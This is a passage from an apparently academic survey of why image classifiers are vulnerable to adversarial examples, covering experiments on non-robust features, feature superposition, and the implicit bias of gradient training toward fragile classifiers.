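| Filtered through the robust network | ERM | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered through an ordinary network | ERM | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images was enough for ERM to produce a partly robust network. Networks of other designs also became partly robust, so the images don't simply encode the weights of the network used to filter them. The new network was much less robust than the filtering network, partly because natural test images differ from filtered ones. With a budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 62% on new filtered images but 48% on natural images.

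In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this robustness with AutoAttack. For a Euclidean budget of 0.5, they found a robust accuracy of about 19%, close to the original figure. Robust accuracy fell to 12% for a max-norm budget of 4/255, which allows changes of Euclidean length up to 0.87. They conclude that filtering the data isn't enough for reliable robustness and that part of the weakness lies in the models. This is a fair limit on the result, but the filtering clearly had an effect, since ERM on the original images gives a robust accuracy of zero at the Euclidean budget.

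### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test whether non-robust features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features were a reliable guide to the true labels. They trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training image. They then used PGD, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, to alter each image to make the network assign it to its target class, and relabelled the image as that class. To a person, nearly every altered image looks unchanged and has the wrong label. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

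They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next in the list, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dog". They did the same with a larger budget on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
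| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more striking, because anyone who learned that rule from the visible content, labelling cats as "deer" for example, would get every natural test image wrong. The new network followed the rule on only 16.2% of the test images and gave the correct label on 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network followed the rule on 65.5% of images and gave the correct label on 5.8%.

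This experiment distinguishes predictive patterns from weaknesses like that of the two-dimensional classifier f₂ = sign(x₁ + 100x₂). An attack on f₂ moves (1, 0) to (0.99, −0.01), and the new label is negative. In the resulting training set, negative labels go with negative x₂ and positive x₁. Because x₂ is zero on all natural inputs, a classifier trained on this set can use only what it has learned about x₁ there, and that gives the wrong answer. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, argue more generally that if adversarial perturbations altered only patterns that are irrelevant to natural images, a network trained on the perturbed images could not do well on natural ones.

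The formal definition is less discriminating than the experiment. It counts x₁ + 100x₂ as a useful, non-robust feature, since the sum equals x₁ on the data and an attacker can reverse it. Nakkiran calls the definition "vacuous" for this reason, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reaches a similar conclusion from linear features f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. For a Euclidean budget, the correlation with the label under attack is

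$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{s}$$

A useful feature can therefore be non-robust in two ways. It may combine many fragile patterns that each help a little, which is what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Or it may mix a robust feature with a useless, fragile one, as f₂ does. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition covers both, but reply that features of the second kind could not have produced the 43.7%.

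### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a problem in which sampling plays no part. The two classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred on μ and −μ:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\;\Sigma)$$

The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. With unlimited data, the estimates are exact, and no classifier has a lower expected risk. If the coordinates are independent, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance, so a coordinate with a small mean can get a large weight if it varies little within a class.

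Suppose people judge by a visible coordinate with a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and there is also a faint coordinate with a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that gives them weights of 4 and 250 gets about one natural input in 28 million wrong, but an attacker who shifts the faint coordinate by 0.2 makes it wrong on practically all of them. A classifier that ignores the faint coordinate is more robust but less accurate, getting 2.3% of natural inputs wrong and 5.5% under an attack of the same length.

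If an attacker changes a typical positive input, (1, 0.1), to (1, −0.1), the altered point is far more likely to belong to the negative class under the exact distribution. An observer who knew that distribution, but not which features people use, would agree with the fragile classifier. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because it is people who decide that the faint coordinate shouldn't count.

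They express the vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's norm treats all directions alike, while the classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. If vᵢ is the variance in direction i, and C sets a penalty on the length of the perturbation, the attack raises the average loss by

$$\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{C v_i}{C v_i-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

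The loss is the negative log-likelihood rather than the error rate. C must be large enough to keep every Cvᵢ above 1. A direction with Cvᵢ = 10 adds 0.23 to the sum, while one with Cvᵢ = 1.1 adds 120. The sum does not include the sample size and, for a fixed total variance, is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions.

Adversarial training leaves the learned means unchanged and inflates the variances. For small budgets, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, it replaces each variance v by

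$$\frac v2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac v\lambda+\frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where λ tends to fall as the budget grows. With λ = 100, the weight of the faint coordinate in the example drops from 250 to about 8, and that of the visible one only from 4 to 3.7.

### Fragile at the lowest possible risk

In the Gaussian model, the classifier is fragile even when the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are all zero. The same was true of f₂, but a robust classifier was equally accurate there, so ERM allowed the fragile one without favouring it. In the Gaussian model, every classifier that largely ignores the faint coordinate has a higher expected risk, and more data would not reduce the large weight on that coordinate.

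Claim (a), that adversarial examples come from leftover sampling errors, is therefore unnecessary in this setting. Claim (b), that an average loss fails to constrain the classifier on improbable inputs, is too weak, because the loss also rewards relying on the faint coordinates, which makes the classifier fail on those inputs. Claim (c) remains correct, because the attacker supplies inputs in which the visible and faint coordinates disagree, which almost never happens in natural data.

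Whether photographs are like this depends on whether the faint patterns add information about the label that the visible content lacks. If the visible content determines the label, a classifier that uses only this content could also reach the lowest expected risk. Even with unlimited data, ERM could then select either this classifier or one that also uses the faint patterns. The experiments show that faint patterns predict the label, but they do not show that the best classifier needs them. In the table above, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than four percentage points. This loss would be expected if the patterns help, but a shortage of training data could also cause it.

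Ilyas and colleagues see no conflict with Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness takes more data, because a learner that has to discard the non-robust features gets less information from each example and so needs more examples. Ilyas and colleagues disagree with Tanay and Griffin about overfitting, since perturbations that only exploited chance patterns in one training sample could not teach a new network to classify unseen images.

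### Leaked robust features

The perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose that a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change it by 0.1. If the target labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them before the attack. The attack then raises the feature by 0.1 in images labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in images labelled "dog". A network could learn this small difference and then use the same robust feature to classify natural images.

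Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. A linear model that used only these features, trained on the set with random targets, classified 23.5% of natural test images correctly. The corresponding accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Goh instead compares the 23.5% with 88%, the result for Restricted ImageNet, and so understates the share that leakage explains. Guessing would give 10%, so leakage explains at least 13 of the 53 percentage points above chance, and nonlinear robust features might explain more.

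On the set with the fixed rule, the same ten features gave an accuracy of 6.8%, worse than guessing. Robust features in that set strongly indicate the wrong label, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed this set to deal with leakage, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its 43.7% accuracy. Although it is the lower figure, 43.7% is therefore the safer evidence.

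### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples without any predictive content. The method attacks one network f while keeping ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random weights, on the correct label. For a target class t and true class y, it minimises

$$\ell(f(x),t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell(f_i(x),y)$$

within the budget. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, transfer here means that a newly trained network also chooses the target class:

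| Attack | Success against f | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training on the attacked images: true labels | Accuracy after training on the attacked images: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two columns repeat the experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on Nakkiran's images learns the visible rule and does worse than chance on the true labels. A fragile network therefore also has weaknesses that don't reflect patterns in the data. An attacker could still use these weaknesses if every predictive but fragile pattern were removed. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares had supported the same conclusion on artificial data, since fitting wrong labels made the network fragile.

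Engstrom and colleagues reply that repairing these other weaknesses would not be enough. They add that ordinary attacks don't avoid the useful features, whereas Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to exclude them. Both points are reasonable, but the row for ordinary PGD also limits their own result. With this budget, the new network followed the visible rule more often than the predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with smaller perturbations.

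*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction, using the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not exploit non-robust features.

The failure of Nakkiran's attacks to transfer also supports the feature account. If networks trained separately on the same kind of data learn the same fragile patterns, an attack on those patterns should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the perturbed images with the fixed rule, made with a ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's images fit this trend because they neither transfer nor teach the true labels. The comparison covers only a few designs, but a purely geometric explanation of transfer does not obviously account for why perturbations that transfer should also be useful for training.

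### Learning from a network's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that networks can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, replaced all the training labels with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Wallace also used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network trained only on the clothing and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

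Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the new network partly copies that earlier network. This would make the result of Ilyas and colleagues a case of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Wallace also gives an example without any predictive features. A small network memorised random labels for 32 random points in a square. Another network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, recovered the original labels of 23 of the 32 points. This is evidence of copying, but the experiment could not test accuracy on new inputs, because random labels follow no pattern that would extend to them.

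Engstrom and colleagues answer that the copying works between networks of different designs, so it must transfer features rather than weights. A new network trained on an image of a horse on grass that another network labels "frog" can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. They also note that Nakkiran's images match the attacked network's labels just as well, but a network trained on them learns nothing about the true labels, so agreement with a trained network can't be sufficient.

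The reply makes a convincing case that predictive patterns exist. But Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence that the patterns are fragile, since a model could be learning from a green background, which is easy to see and hard to remove. Showing that the patterns are fragile also requires the small perturbation budget and the control for robust features.

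### Do the features survive other training methods?

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features are useful in any deeper sense. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by filtering images through a robust and an ordinary network, and used each version to train networks in four ways. These were supervised training on labels; contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images.

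For the least favourable training method, this ratio was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.65 with supervised training but only 0.14 with diffusion. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

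The way they built the images puts non-robust features at a disadvantage in this test. Filtering through an ordinary network produces an image that looks much like the unrelated picture it started from, with the predictive pattern hidden in it. A network trained to fill in patches or remove noise will mostly learn about the visible picture, which has nothing to do with the label. A low ratio therefore shows that methods without labels don't pick up the faint patterns, but those patterns may still predict labels. The finding about transfer is more informative, because if fragile patterns in the data were the whole cause of adversarial examples, the training method should matter less than it does.

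The patterns do not seem peculiar to everyday photographs. Mouton and colleagues report useful non-robust features throughout their medical image sets.

### More features than dimensions

A proposal revived in 2025 places the weakness in the way networks store features. Many researchers who study the inside of neural networks assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. Directions at right angles don't affect one another, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m of these. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store more than m by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

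$$v_j\cdot\sum_i a_i v_i \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The last sum is interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of three feature directions in a plane, 120° apart. When one feature is active, the readings of the other two are negative and a ReLU sets them to zero, so recovery is perfect. But when all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the layer's output is the same as for an input with no active features.

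Natural inputs rarely activate many overlapping features at once, but an attacker can choose an input that does. Suppose the attacker can change each input feature by 0.05, and 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Changing the target directly raises its reading by 0.05, while changing the other 100 raises it by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Many small contributions add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, but superposition gives a reason for the contributions to exist.

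Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. They trained 30 copies on data of varying sparsity. Networks trained on sparser features stored more of them per dimension, and those that stored more were more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input, except that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the same kind of network store fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, interference was about half as strong after adversarial training.

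The first of these interventions changes the data as well as the sparsity. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should have made the sparser cases look more robust, not less.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) removed superposition altogether. In their artificial task, each input contains a block of numbers for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. They could therefore recompute the true class after any attack. A linear network has to pass the input through m dimensions before it chooses a class. When m was well below k, the networks were more than 95% accurate but had adversarial examples. When m equalled k, the directions for the classes settled at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed.

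They also derived the best perturbation for turning class s into class t. It changes the evidence for every class i in proportion to wᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where wᵢ is the network's direction for class i. PGD found perturbations that closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is unsurprising in a linear network, where the formula is the gradient, so the transfer results are more informative. When the classes' inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random weights arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

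These toy networks are fragile because of approximation error in the technical sense. With too few dimensions, no choice of weights can rank all the sums correctly, so even unlimited data would not help. Superposition also provides a concrete mechanism for claim (b). Interference is harmless on most natural inputs, so it adds little to the average loss.

### Superposition in image networks

Nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a large image network, so the evidence there is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, on each network's activations. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and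 Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also activated more dictionary entries in the last stage of the network than clean images did (351 against 126), although FGSM attacks hardly changed the number.

Good reconstruction is an uncertain measure of superposition, because adversarial training might make activations simpler without reducing superposition. The survey notes that Gorton and Lewis did not test for such confounders. It also cites Bereska and colleagues, who counted features by how evenly activity spreads over the dictionary and found that the count can rise as networks become more robust.

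Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and looked at how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the overlaps between the classes' output directions predicted these side effects well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat across these widths, according to the survey, so these overlaps can't be the main reason the wider networks are fragile, though superposition in earlier layers could still contribute. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

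### One account or two?

Superposition and non-robust features are compatible, despite the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines them. It argues that adversarial training drops the features that an attack can easily flip, which also tend to interfere most with other features, and that a network with fewer features has less need to overlap them. This would also explain why networks trained on the images that Ilyas and colleagues filtered through a robust network were more robust, since they would have fewer features to store.

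The accounts differ over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the relation between the data and the attacker's norm. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain even the success of training on mislabelled images, because the perturbations would contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. They do not test this, and the explanation would work only if the new network shared enough of the old one's arrangement of features, or if the perturbation itself contained real evidence for the target class.

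Widening a network should distinguish the two causes of its fragility. If a network is fragile only because it has too few dimensions, it should become robust when it has enough, as Stevinson and colleagues' linear networks did. The classifier in the Gaussian example is fragile even though it has a dimension for each of its two features.

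## Why training selects fragile classifiers when robust ones exist, from 2021

Even a network with room for every feature can end up fragile because of how training sets its weights. ERM minimises only empirical risk, and in a large network infinitely many settings of the weights bring the training error to zero. Some of these may give robust classifiers and others fragile ones, like f₁ and f₂ in the two-dimensional example. They are equally good under the ERM objective, so the training algorithm determines which one results. An algorithm's tendency to reach certain solutions among those that fit the data equally well is called its implicit bias.

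In the two-dimensional example, gradient descent would lead to the robust classifier, f₁. Suppose a linear classifier starts with both weights near zero. Each step changes the weight on a coordinate in proportion to that coordinate's values in the training data. The second coordinate is always zero in that data, so its weight never changes, while the weight on the first keeps growing and the classifier approaches f₁. ERM permits f₂, but ordinary training would not produce it. Explaining fragile networks therefore requires showing that implicit bias can also favour a fragile solution.

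### Linear classifiers and the choice of norm

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) connected implicit bias to robustness for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier separates two classes perfectly. With the exponential loss, an example with score s in favour of its correct class contributes e⁻ˢ, which never reaches zero. Scaling up all the weights therefore always lowers the loss, so they grow without limit, although only their direction affects the predictions.

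As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for most of the loss. If two examples have scores of 1 and 2, multiplying the weights by 10 makes the loss on the nearer one 22,000 times the loss on the other. Training therefore keeps turning the boundary away from the nearest examples. In the limit, gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that can fool the classifier on at least one training example, so no linear classifier is more robust on the training set.

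That holds for Euclidean distance. Other training methods maximise the distance in other norms:

| Training method | What one step changes | Attacks that the limit resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Every weight, in proportion to its gradient | Limited Euclidean length |
| Coordinate descent | Only the weight with the largest gradient | Limited change to each input |
| Sign gradient descent | Every weight, by the same amount | Limited sum of absolute changes |

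The difference can be large. Suppose the training set is one positive example and its negative mirror image, where the positive example has one coordinate equal to 1 and 10,000 coordinates equal to 0.02. Gradient descent makes the weights proportional to the example itself, while coordinate descent puts all the weight on the large coordinate. The gradient descent classifier withstands changes of up to 2.24 in Euclidean distance, but in the max norm it fails at 0.025 per coordinate, which is less than 8/255. The coordinate descent classifier withstands changes of up to 1 in either norm. Both classifiers have zero training error, and they differ only because of the optimiser.

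The model's design also affects robustness, even when it does not change which functions the model can compute. A linear convolutional network computes ordinary linear functions, but Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent makes it robust in a norm defined on the input's frequencies. Adversarial training has its own limiting classifier, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses how fast linear classifiers approach it.

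### Small parameters are not the same as a distant boundary

The maximum-margin result takes a different form for networks with ReLU units. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) traces the result from a 2018 theorem about linear models to Lyu and Li's 2019 theorem about homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Two-layer ReLU networks are homogeneous.

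The theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough that every training example is on the correct side, the direction of the parameters θ converges to a candidate solution of

$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

where N_θ(x) is the network's output and its sign is the predicted class. A candidate satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which generalise the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum. It need not be the actual minimum.

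This problem favours small parameters rather than a boundary far from the data. In a linear classifier, small parameters also put the boundary far away, because the length of the weight vector is the slope of the output, and for a given output, a gentler slope means a greater distance to the boundary. In a ReLU network, the two goals can conflict.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training points at right angles to one another, each of length √d, half labelled positive and half negative. Two networks each have one hidden neuron per point and output exactly 1 or −1 on all of them. Each neuron in the first network has a threshold, so it outputs zero unless the input is fairly close to its point. The second network's neurons have no thresholds and half the weight.

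The second network has smaller parameters, so it is a better solution to the maximum-margin problem. But each training point lies on the edge of activating every neuron except its own. A small step towards all the negative points at once slightly activates half the neurons, and their outputs add up. A perturbation of length 2√2, about 2.8, flips the label of any positive point, whatever the dimension. The network with thresholds withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/2, which is 27.7 for d = 3,072.

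### The theorem for separate training points

Vardi and colleagues prove that this outcome is general for two-layer ReLU networks. They assume m training points of length √d with at least a fixed share in each class. If p is the largest inner product between two different points, ignoring signs, they also require

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

Some large enough network fits these points and withstands perturbations on the order of √d at every one. No classifier could do better by more than a constant factor, because the points are at most 2√d apart. Yet for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a single vector with length on the order of √(d/m), added to some training points and subtracted from the others, changes the predicted label of every one. If the number of points m is proportional to d and their inner products stay bounded, the length of this vector does not grow with the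 dimension.

The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the positively labelled training points minus the sum of the negatively labelled ones. An attacker can therefore compute its direction from the data without seeing the network, and the same perturbation works on every network to which gradient flow could converge. In this setting, that explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on the same data.

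The limit on m is strict, allowing only 1,024 examples when the points are exactly orthogonal and d = 3,072. With random points, m can grow only about as fast as √d. In experiments with random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues used up to d^1.5 examples and still found a single short perturbation that flipped every example on the margin. Those examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the researchers trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice, to get close to the training limit that the theory describes.

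### A hundred clusters

The theorem covers only the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs by replacing the points with clusters. The k cluster centres each have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and inputs scatter around them with Gaussian noise. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the training labels give only the class, not the cluster.

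Suppose 100 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 50 in each class, have exactly orthogonal centres of length 55.4. A classifier can score an input by dividing its component along each centre by that centre's length, then adding the results for the positive clusters and subtracting those for the negative ones. An input at a positive centre scores 1, because the result is 1 for that centre and 0 for the others.

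Suppose the input's component along every positive centre falls by 0.01 and its component along every negative centre rises by 0.01. These 100 small changes together lower the score from 1 to 0. The perturbation has length √(d/k), or 5.5. The input is still clearly in its original cluster, with a component of 0.99 along that centre and at most 0.01 along any other. A classifier that picks the nearest centre would withstand perturbations of length up to 39.2, half the distance between two centres.

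A ReLU network can carry out the fragile method with two hidden neurons. One has weights that point along the average of the positive centres, and the other has weights that point along the average of the negative centres. The squares of the network's parameters can add up to only about 0.5. A network with a neuron and a threshold for each cluster gives the same scores at the centres and would withstand perturbations of up to 27.7, but the squares of its parameters add up to about 200. A preference for small parameters therefore favours averaging.

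A KKT point need not have the smallest possible parameters, so instead of relying on this comparison, Frei and colleagues prove that every KKT point has the same weakness. The KKT conditions make each neuron's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. If the total weight on one cluster were much smaller than on the rest, the network could not give that cluster's examples a score of 1, so all clusters must receive total weights of the same order. The network is therefore sensitive to movement along all k centres at once. Moving an input against their combined direction changes the output at a rate of about √(k/d) per unit of distance. The output starts at order 1, so a distance of about √(d/k) is enough to flip its sign.

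Frei and colleagues also construct a network that classifies new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations of size √d/8. The trained network is just as accurate on new inputs, but a single perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its classification of nearly all of them. The result holds for any number of neurons and for any training set with more than about k ln²d examples, up to a size that grows faster than any power of d, so more data within this range do not help. The training set contains enough information for a robust classifier, since a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same tight clusters would fail only under perturbations of order √d.

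### Noise, time and the limit of training

The formal conditions are much narrower than the idea behind them. For ten exactly orthogonal clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the conditions of Frei and colleagues require noise with a standard deviation of at most about 0.017 in each coordinate. Each cluster then has a radius of at most about 0.9, while its centre is 55 from the origin. Natural image classes are far less compact.

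Gradient flow also reaches its limit only after infinite time. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) train two ReLU neurons by ordinary gradient descent on two points, at −1 and 1. The implicit bias here favours robustness and should bring the boundary to 0, halfway between the points. The paper proves that, for almost all starting weights that already classify both points correctly, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. In more than 10% of the successful runs, getting within 0.01 of the best position would take over 10⁴⁰ steps.

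The practical loss in this example is small, though. The minimum shortfall they prove for a standard random start is less than 3% of the best margin, and a boundary slightly off centre is hardly fragile. The slow rate is a greater problem for the theorems about KKT points, because real networks stop training long before they get close to one.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, address that problem by following gradient descent for a finite number of steps. They fix the output weights, start the other weights very small and use orthogonal clusters with noise of standard deviation 1. After enough steps, every positive neuron points almost exactly along the average of the positive cluster centres, and every negative neuron along the average of the negative ones. Clean accuracy is then nearly perfect, but robust accuracy is nearly zero for perturbations of order √(d/k).

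Their proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which would mean ten billion dimensions for ten clusters if the unstated constant were 1. In their simulation, which used ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions with the same noise and 1,000 examples, the neurons still learned the averages. The behaviour evidently extends well beyond the conditions under which anyone has proved it.

### A different activation function

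Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether the same training could find the individual clusters if the neurons were different. They scale the centres to length 1, so that averaging fails at 1/√k and the nearest-centre rule at √2/2, or 0.71. Their polynomial ReLU replaces a neuron's usual output with

$$\frac{[\max(0,\,w\cdot x)]^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

For p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For larger p and an input of length 1, it is the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector. With p = 3, an input at 60° to the weight vector produces a quarter of the ReLU output.

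The change matters early in training, when the weights are small and neurons mostly change direction. Suppose a neuron's weight vector has a cosine of 0.6 with one centre of its class and 0.5 with another. With the ordinary ReLU, both centres pull equally hard, so the two cosines become more alike and the neuron drifts towards the average. With p = 3, the pulls are proportional to the squares of the cosines, 0.36 and 0.25, so the ratio between the cosines grows and the neuron ends up pointing at the nearer centre. With p = 2, the pulls are proportional to the cosines themselves, so the ratio stays the same.

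In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that training would complete this process. Li, Pan and colleagues proved the half of the conjecture about averaging in a slightly different setting. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other half for p above 2, which agrees with the calculation above. If the clusters are tight and the starting weights are small, gradient flow finds a network that withstands perturbations of almost 0.71, without training on adversarial examples. The proof uses a squared loss and an equal number of examples from each cluster.

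They also show that no classifier can withstand perturbations of 0.71 on all clusters, and that the classifier with the lowest expected risk comes very close to that limit. Accuracy therefore does not require sacrificing robustness here, unlike in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, where the most accurate classifier is fragile because it relies on a faint coordinate.

Extra depth did not help in their simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A four-layer ReLU network was fragile, as were a two-layer ReLU network, a network with smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier. The polynomial network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible. One simulation is limited evidence about deep networks, but this one makes it unlikely that averaging happens only in two-layer networks.

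The support is weaker on real images. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, a task in which each digit could act as a cluster. Networks with larger p withstood stronger max-norm attacks and were slightly more accurate on clean digits. However, their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the cluster model's explanation does not directly apply. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for clusters in the internal representations of pretrained models, which are a more promising place to find them.

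### More detailed labels

A two-layer ReLU network can also learn the clusters separately if it is trained to predict the cluster rather than the class. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that such a network develops neurons whose weight vectors each point towards one cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d.

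Neither the two class labels nor the more detailed cluster labels determine how robust the classifier will be. Li, Pan and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the clusters with almost no loss and is still fragile. For each cluster, it uses a neuron that points along that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Gradient descent does not reach this network because, with cluster labels, its implicit bias happens to favour separate features.

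To test the effect on images, they trained one ResNet18 to sort CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and another to recognise all ten classes. The second network was more robust than the first on the two-group task. The same held for sorting MNIST digits into odd and even. Yet ordinary networks that recognise all ten CIFAR-10 classes are the standard example of fragility, so labels at that level of detail remove only a small part of the problem. Each class may contain many clusters, such as different breeds and poses of dog, but nobody has labelled these to test whether finer labels would help more.

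### Can averaging account for errors on photographs?

The cluster model predicts that a network will misclassify an input after a change of about 1/√k of the input's length, where k is the number of clusters. With 100 clusters, that is 10%. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 28, and ordinary networks have practically no robust accuracy at a distance of 0.5, which is less than 2% of that length. Averaging would need about 3,000 clusters to explain this fragility, or about 800 if the images are first centred by subtracting the average image, which roughly halves their length. The conditions of Frei and colleagues allow at most about 300 clusters for data with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, even without noise.

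This comparison is rough because it ignores the constants in the theorems, and because a deep network can amplify small changes in ways that a two-layer network cannot. Averaging may well contribute to the fragility of image classifiers, but on present evidence the proven form of the effect is too weak to be the whole cause.

### Does implicit bias repair the ERM explanation or replace it?

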